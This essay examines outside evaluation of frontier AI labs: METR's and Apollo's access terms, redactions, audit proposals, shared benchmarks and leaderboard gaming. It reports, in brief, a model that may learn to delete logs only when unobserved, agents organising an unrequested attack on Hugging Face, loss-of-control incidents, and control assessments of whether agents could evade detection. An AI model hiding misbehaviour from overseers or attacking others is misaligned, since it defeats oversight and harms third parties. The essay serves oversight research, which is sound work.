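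Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics say the November terms fall far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with that employee. Zvi adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

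OpenAI replied that nobody has yet established standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The critics are right about Altman's promise, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking. But the assessors do get deep access to the subjects they cover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies saved during training), depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's team may be able to find out whether ChatGPT's training rewarded deception, which no amount of questioning it from outside would show.

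Little of this work concerns products in use. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and inside the company. Anthropic does not share customer data with METR, so METR could not use its new access to count how often Claude gave women with chest pain weaker advice than men. This emphasis comes partly from the evaluators. METR, for example, studies loss of control and has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release.

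### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

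METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three parts. An alignment assessment would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems. If a company notices that a model deletes its logs and trains it until the deletions stop, the model may have learned not to delete logs, or it may have learned to delete them only when nobody would notice. A short list of recent incidents fits either explanation, so the evaluator needs to know which behaviours the company has trained the model to stop. A control assessment would test whether agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. The last part would measure how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

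OpenAI agreed to part of this. It acknowledged in a footnote that METR's alignment assessment was narrower than METR had proposed, because it covers a single training run and METR had wanted a broad survey. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR will not be able to tell whether the problems it finds there are typical. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a second assessment, of its monitoring systems, though the two organizations have not settled its scope. None of the four agreements covers how AI affects the pace of OpenAI's research.

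Anthropic's terms come closer to the proposal, particularly on publication and contact with staff. METR has an interest in the proposal, which describes how developers could work with it. Other evaluators might have asked for different things, such as access to records of real use, though METR's interest doesn't make its requests unreasonable.

### Who decides what gets published

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed at the top of its published summary that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. The terms for the Hugging Face report were looser. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could redact other non-public information. OpenAI limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model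 was trained and used.

To help readers judge such cuts, METR opened the report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR had included a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies. Readers can learn from these statements whether METR thinks the missing material matters, but not what it is.

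METR knew that its report on the Hugging Face attack might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admits that this influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its main claims and conclusions. METR takes no money from the companies, but it cannot do this work without their cooperation.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Under the terms Anthropic announced that week, the company cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices.

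OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but does not allow redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to employees, which it cannot publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule guards against publishing office rumours, but it also means Apollo may have to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and OpenAI might then guess who said it.

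Employees have a particular reason to worry about this, because OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. Zvi describes the stated reason as some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. The three researchers say the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to, and they see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that same week. Nobody at the company had a good answer to why this was necessary after what Altman had said.

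Companies must be able to discipline employees who give away secrets, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But as Zvi points out, even a justified dismissal could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Private interviews, which METR asked for in October, would help only if employees were also confident about what they were allowed to disclose.

### Trade secrets and security

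Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators can see. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can fine-tune a model and inspect its safety filters will learn how to bypass those filters, and a leak would give criminals the same knowledge. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and other details of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers, as METR does with most of the leading ones, may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

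Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. But a group with 25 technical staff would be an attractive target if it kept several companies' secrets on its own computers.

Most of these risks involve information leaking out of the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of which files an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. Evaluators can also run experiments on a model's internals through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. Anthropic took a similar approach when it provided METR with company laptops and office space. These arrangements take up employees' time,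 and OpenAI's staff had to assemble data and answer questions while still investigating the attack themselves.

Security is a weaker reason for a company to limit which questions an evaluator may ask. OpenAI could have let METR examine whether its safeguards worked, then redacted the details that would help an attacker. Limited time is a better reason to fix the scope, since three people with six days could not have investigated everything, but someone other than the company could choose that scope.

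Redactions are harder to judge when a trade secret may also explain what went wrong. A company's training methods are commercially valuable, but they may also be the reason that the model's agents attacked another company. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. One solution would be to publish a redacted report and give the full version to a regulator with the power to act on it.

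### What volunteers can show

A report on one company can establish that something is possible, whether or not that company is typical. Before July 2026, people could reasonably have doubted that hundreds of AI agents would organise an attack nobody had asked for, but METR's report showed that this can happen. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that a particular argument was weak, and that finding doesn't depend on how typical Anthropic is either.

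Estimates of how common a problem is do depend on it, because so far the companies have all been volunteers. Suppose that a share $p$ of developers have a serious hidden problem, that developers with the problem agree to an inspection with probability $c_1$, and that the others agree with probability $c_0$. The share of inspected companies that have the problem is then

$$q = \frac{p\,c_1}{p\,c_1 + (1-p)\,c_0}$$

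If half of all developers have the problem, and one in five of them agrees to inspection compared with four in five of the others, $q$ is 20 per cent. Even perfect inspectors would then find the problem in only a fifth of the companies they visited. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The bias can also run toward alarming findings. OpenAI invited METR in July because of an attack that had become public, so that investigation was bound to find something alarming. The pilot behind the Frontier Risk Report is less subject to this bias because four companies took part over the same four weeks. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens more incidents during the pilot. METR probably did not learn of every incident, so the true number is likely higher. The Frontier Risk Report does not cover developers outside the pilot, such as xAI.

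### What laws and promises require

Compulsory inspections would remove the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, but the main rules do not require them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and they commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are exempt in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one.

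The code also requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and match these to their three levels. On that reading, "best practice" is only AL1, so a company could comply by giving evaluators black-box access and very little information. They add that the standards may change. If employee-level access becomes common, companies may find it harder to call AL1 best practice.

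California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to let evaluators in. The act also protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, though this protection does not clearly cover staff who talk to an outside evaluator such as METR.

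California can also seek information through the courts. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not ruled on these claims. If the case proceeds, the state can seek internal documents that OpenAI did not offer to METR, and OpenAI will not be able to limit the state to seven agreed questions.

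The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which it says include independent assessments of its safety controls. Zvi noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, and fears that the company is retreating to the easier promise.

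### A proposal for regular audits

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these individually negotiated visits with regular audits, similar to financial audits. Auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The audits would therefore include deployed products, which the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly leave out.

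Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. This was the highest level anyone had reached in January 2026, when the paper was written, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all leading developers. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, whereas OpenAI's four narrow assessments look more like AAL-1 with unusually good materials. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

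The proposal also tries to make auditors less dependent on the companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people who moved between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation from poor ones. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after scandals at Enron and other companies showed that auditors can fail when they depend on the companies they audit.

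Several people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain influence and possibly income from a system like this. They also know better than most people where the current arrangements fall short. Finding enough auditors is a more practical difficulty. Placing six people at one company would take about a quarter of METR's technical staff, and Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow rapidly without any loss of quality.

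Even a well-staffed team cannot yet do what AAL-4 requires. OpenAI assured the Hugging Face investigators that it had not edited the transcripts it gave them. The investigators saw no sign of editing and traced a sample of messages to check for missing agents, but they had no direct access to the systems that held the originals.

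## Shared tests, shared results and shared computing

AI companies have room for only a few outside evaluators. Everyone else can stretch their limited money and computing power by pooling them. Suppose ten universities want to know whether chatbots give weaker advice to women with chest pain than to men. If they agree on one set of test cases and share the replies, they pay to run each model once instead of ten times. Their results are comparable because everyone used the same cases, and a small clinic with no programmers can contribute by writing some of the cases.

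### BIG-bench and HELM

BIG-bench, published in 2022, began as an open call for tests and grew to 204 tasks from 450 people at 132 institutions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls it a broad community effort that included teams from OpenAI and Google. The contributors' employers bore most of the cost. Running all 204 tasks was impractical for most groups, so later work mostly used a subset of 23. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the subset excluded, among others, tasks with too few examples and tasks on which a model had already beaten the average human. Models soon caught up on many of the 23 as well, and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced harder replacements.

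HELM, from Stanford University, addressed the separate problem that each developer chose its own tests for its models. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) chose 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about a passage or summarising news, and looked up which of them anyone had used to test 30 well-known models. On average, each model had been tested on 17.9 per cent of the scenarios, fewer than three of the 16. Some prominent models had no scenario in common. The team then ran the models itself under the same conditions and raised the average to 96.0 per cent. Including 26 further scenarios, this took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees to companies and about 19,500 hours of GPU time.

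The conditions matter because small changes in how a prompt presents examples could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30 to 80 per cent. HELM also measured things that developers seldom reported. Meta's OPT was the best of the 30 models at predicting the text of tweets in African American English, yet it did much worse on them than on tweets in White English (2.114 bits per byte against 1.506; lower is better).

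HELM no longer keeps up with new models. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained it since 1 June 2026, and they will not add new evaluations to its leaderboards. The policy also says maintainers lack time to support research collaborations. A shared test needs people to maintain it for years, but a university researcher usually gets more credit for a new paper than for maintenance.

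### Software and tests that anyone can run

The UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for free in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results. A researcher can change the model or the scorer without rewriting the rest. A companion collection has more than 100 ready-made tests, many of them from outside contributors. The British government pays for the core software, and other groups still build on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), for example, describes a mathematics test whose agent runs on Inspect.

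Inspect can save a small group months of programming, but the group still has to pay to run a commercial model and gets no more access to it than any other customer.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities, is best known for its tests of how fast AI chips run. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons hides about half of the test's roughly 24,000 prompts so that developers cannot train on them. Other models mark the replies, and each chatbot gets one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". In October 2025 MLCommons added a draft test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The consortium's members, whose fees support it, include companies whose products it grades.

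A common grade lets a buyer compare products without relying on each seller's own tests. But AILuminate's first version graded replies to single prompts, so it would not detect a chatbot that slowly encourages a user's delusions over several months.

### Pooling results

Most people who test a model publish a score and little else. In February 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI according to its organisation page, launched a shared collection of results. In the format described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), each record includes who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings and how they calculated the score, and can also include every question and reply. Software converts existing logs from Inspect, HELM and another common testing program into this format. By 4 May 2026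 the collection had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that running them all again would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The project depends on contributors and rewards the most active with co-authorship.

The extra details matter because two scores with the same name may measure different things. People had reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, because they had used different testing software. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, causes similar confusion:

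$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Here $L$ is the model's total penalty on the text, calculated as in training, and $N$ is the length of the text. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if $N$ counts tokens and 8.79 if it counts words. Someone who compressed the model, measured 6 by counting tokens and compared it with a published 8.79 would wrongly think that compression had improved the model.

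Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 of HELM's tests and compared the replies one by one. On one test, the official replies from a Pythia model were blank and scored zero, whereas the new run produced real but poor answers. On another, the two runs used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. The average scores alone would not have revealed why the results differed.

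A shared format cannot recover details that nobody recorded, and 98 per cent of the results in the collection do not include the provider or platform that ran the model. Two providers can serve the same weights and get different replies, so these results are a poor guide to how any particular product behaves.

### What one shared run saves

Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős test makes the savings easy to calculate. Paul Erdős was a mathematician famous for the hundreds of problems he posed, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) sets a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, so one model's run costs at most

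$$68 \times \$300 = \$20{,}400$$

Ten groups that each ran the test on the same model could spend $204,000 in total. Sharing the results of a single run would save up to $183,600, but nobody would have replicated the run independently.

In Epoch's official run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and spent over $220,000 in total, more than the ten groups would have. Astra solved those two problems every time, in six attempts at one and four at the other, and never for more than $271. It also solved three others, but each of those solutions cost more than $300. The other nine runs, under the official limit, would therefore probably have found the same two solutions, and larger budgets were a better use of the money.

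Replication is more valuable for catching mistakes. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose in a footnote to *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when they tested it, so their software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. At those costs, Astra's whole run must have cost more than $36,000. Epoch found the error and disallowed a third solution, which had cost $405, but Astra had paced its work by the wrong budget throughout. Ten groups using Epoch's software would all have made this mistake, whereas a group with its own software might have caught it.

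As a sensible compromise, one group could publish its full transcripts and a second could rerun ten of the problems with different software. At the official limit, this would add $3,000 to the $20,400.

Adamczewski and Bloom give another reason for shared tests. AI companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely say how many they tried, so nobody can work out a success rate. Results on a fixed list of problems include the failures too. The success rate affects the cost of each solution, which is about $10,000 at $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate.

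### Why testing is getting more expensive

The price of running an AI model at a given level of ability has fallen quickly, but this does not necessarily make it cheaper to test the best models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined records of how many tokens models used on three tests with the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. For models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. But the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and write out much more reasoning before they answer. The second estimate is based on only a handful of record-setting models for each test.

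If a test without a spending limit cost $20,400 this year, testing next year's best model would cost between $61,000 and $367,000 at these rates. Epoch's $300 limit prevents that, but a low limit may end a test too early and understate what the model can do. A group with little money could wait a year and run an equally capable model for a fifth or a tenth of the price, but by then the developer may well have replaced the model that people were using.

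Agents are especially expensive to test because each task can take hundreds of steps. Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) report in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on each of nine tests. Running each model eight times on each test would cost about $320,000.

One run per task is often not enough to show how reliable an agent is. On one customer-service test, an agent that succeeded 60 per cent of the time succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25 per cent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, that figure would have been $0.6^8$, or about 2 per cent. The agent must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which matters to a business that wants to use it. The leaderboard has paused its tests of new models to work on reliability.

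Researchers found that they could run older tests, which have fixed questions and answers, with 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best reduction so far is 2 to 3.5 times. Sharing results may therefore save more money on agents than shortening the tests, if people publish the full records. Ghosh and colleagues complain that a developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay for much the same run. They recommend the EvalEval Coalition's collection as a remedy. Most of them helped create it, but their calculations don't depend on it.

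### Joint trials

Government institutes have tested models together since November 2024, when British, American and Singaporean staff tried a common procedure on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. A larger group then tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes found that people had to check an AI grader's marks. A third exercise, in 2025, covered the risk that agents might leak private data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Each government paid for its own staff. Since December 2025 the group has called itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

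A single institute would have struggled to find native speakers of ten languages who could also judge a chatbot's replies. The shared exercises also help separate differences caused by the model from those caused by the testers. Open-weight models let every institute examine the same system, but the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, which have their own filters and hidden instructions.

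In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other and paid for its own work. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions in tests of whether models invent facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more false statements. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. The companies published their results in August and did not commit to a second round.

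A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, so this was a stricter test than one a company runs on its own models. It was less independent than a test by an outsider, because each company knew that the rival it was testing was about to publish findings about the tester's models. Neither company saw the other's weights or training data.

### Sharing computers and model internals

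The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers computing time, data and models, and by mid-2025 it had supported about 400 teams. A government task force had estimated that the full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The pilot has relied on existing government computers and donations, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia, $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft and $1.25 million in credits from OpenAI. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a permanent operations centre.

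This could help a university group that needs a hundred GPUs for a month. But it is not a programme for studying language models, and many of the teams use AI for medicine, farming or weather forecasting. More computing time also does not give researchers access to Claude's internals.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with a $9 million grant from the same foundation, addresses the problem much more directly. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research literature and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals. One reason is the models' size. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which is more than eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece can hold. The median project at leading conferences used four GPUs.

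With NDIF, many researchers share one copy of the model. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, such as "process this prompt, suppress the 'anxiety' pattern at layer 40 and return the probabilities of the next word". The NNsight software records these steps as a graph without running them and sends it to a server where the model is already loaded. The server carries out the steps and returns only the values she asked for. She can therefore do most of what white-box access allows without owning GPUs.

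The service offers open-weight models. The same method would work on a closed model, but only if its developer agreed to run the server.

### Errors and saturation

When many people rely on one test, its mistakes affect all of their results. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version of FrontierMath, its best-known set of mathematics problems. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, counts 135 problems that Epoch corrected and 12 that it removed. Together these are 42 per cent of the original 350, and systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch said the update addressed errors in that share of the set. Epoch keeps most of the problems secret to keep them out of training data, but this secrecy also prevented outside mathematicians from checking them.

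Public tests go wrong too. After OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the company recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, but it has since estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If nobody can pass a broken task, a model that solves 80 per cent of the working ones will score only

$$0.7 \times 80\% = 56\%$$

All models lose marks in the same way, so their ranking may still be correct, but a buyer who takes the 56 per cent at face value will underestimate the model. The ranking will also be wrong if some models have memorised the official answers.

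Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) is a leaderboard that publishes every request and reply. In June 2026, about six months after the leaderboard's release, CRFM disclosed that its software had left out the passages that some questions referred to. Because the requests were public, anyone could confirm the fault and see which questions it affected.

Good tests also stop being useful once models can pass them. When Epoch launched FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on the corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after launch. Each problem had taken a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks to write. At three weeks each, the 50 problems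 would have taken one mathematician about three years.

The same could happen to the Erdős test. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI plans to leave out solved problems when it tests models that might have trained on the solutions, so the test will shrink for those models.

People can still use a saturated test to detect when a later version of a model gets worse, but not to tell which of two leading models is better or how far either one's ability exceeds what the test can measure. Groups that pool their money for a test therefore need to set some aside for its replacement.

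### Testing in private and publishing the best score

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads two anonymous replies and picks the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores, and if models $A$ and $B$ have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the predicted chance that $A$ wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these votes and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and release only the best. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4. This selection can inflate scores even if the versions are equally good. If chance moves each score by about 5 points in either direction, the best of 27 equal versions will on average score about 10 points too high. By the formula, a model with a 10-point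 lead wins 51.4 per cent of votes. Users would barely notice that difference, but it could move a model up several places in a close ranking.

Companies also learned from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of a model's training data that came from the Arena from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a separate test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They also found that the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired.

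The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. They said they published scores only for models that the developer released, so a company could not advertise the score of a version nobody else could use. They also said the paper's simulation was flawed because it attributed a better model's higher score to luck.

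The reply is right that some of the 27 versions were probably better than others, and picking a better model is ordinary product development. But publishing only the released model's score doesn't remove the luck unless that score comes from new votes after release. The rule also didn't work as intended for Llama 4. Meta's entry, which reached second place, was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

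*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that some of its authors work for Cohere, which has its own models in the Arena and started the investigation because it thought one of them was appearing too rarely. The paper's main proposals, that the Arena limit private testing and publish every score, including the bad ones, would apply to Cohere too.

### Developers that pay for their own tests

OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and could see most of them with their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Other companies had less information about the test than OpenAI did, and readers of the early scores couldn't take this into account, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the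 problems. Epoch has found other funders for some of its later work, including Schmidt Sciences, which supported the collection of unsolved problems in the FrontierMath series with a grant.

Companies that sell AI models have also helped build leaderboards. Stanford built HELM Arabic with Arabic AI, whose own model ranked first, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. Anyone can check the scoring against the published requests and responses, but that can't show whether a different choice of tests would have put another model first.

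Commercial testers have a similar conflict of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about private evaluators such as Scale AI that hide some or all of their tests. Scale created SWE-bench Pro and also sells training data to developers. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. The Arena's operators have since formed a company that sells testing to the developers it ranks.

Public money avoids these conflicts, but there is much less of it. Gundlach and colleagues observe that rising costs have left much of the most advanced testing to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which share only some of their data. Developer funding does less damage if the organisers disclose it before the first results, give every developer the same access to the questions and publish the scores whoever wins.

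### Which part of the gap each effort can close

Sharing tests, results and computing mainly increases how much research gets done, because the same budget covers more models and questions. It makes that research more independent only if people outside the companies that build the models choose the tests and control publication.

| Shared effort | What it can add | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
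| Inspect | Tests that small groups can run and adapt | Fees for running models, or deeper access |
| AILuminate | Comparable safety grades for chatbots | Evidence from long, real conversations |
| Every Eval Ever | Reuse of results, and checks on conflicting scores | Settings that testers never recorded |
| Government trials | Common methods, languages and expertise | Findings specific to closed products |
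| OpenAI–Anthropic trial | Scrutiny by skilled rivals | Independence from the industry |
| National AI Research Resource | Computing for universities | Access to closed models |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Experiments inside large open models | Experiments inside Claude or ChatGPT |

Outsiders already test commercial models a great deal. In the Every Eval Ever collection, five companies made 23 of the 24 most-tested models. But most of those tests use prepared questions, often sent through a programming interface instead of the public app. If ten universities shared a set of chest-pain cases, they could cheaply check after every update which chatbots give women different advice, but they could not find out how many women had received the weaker advice.
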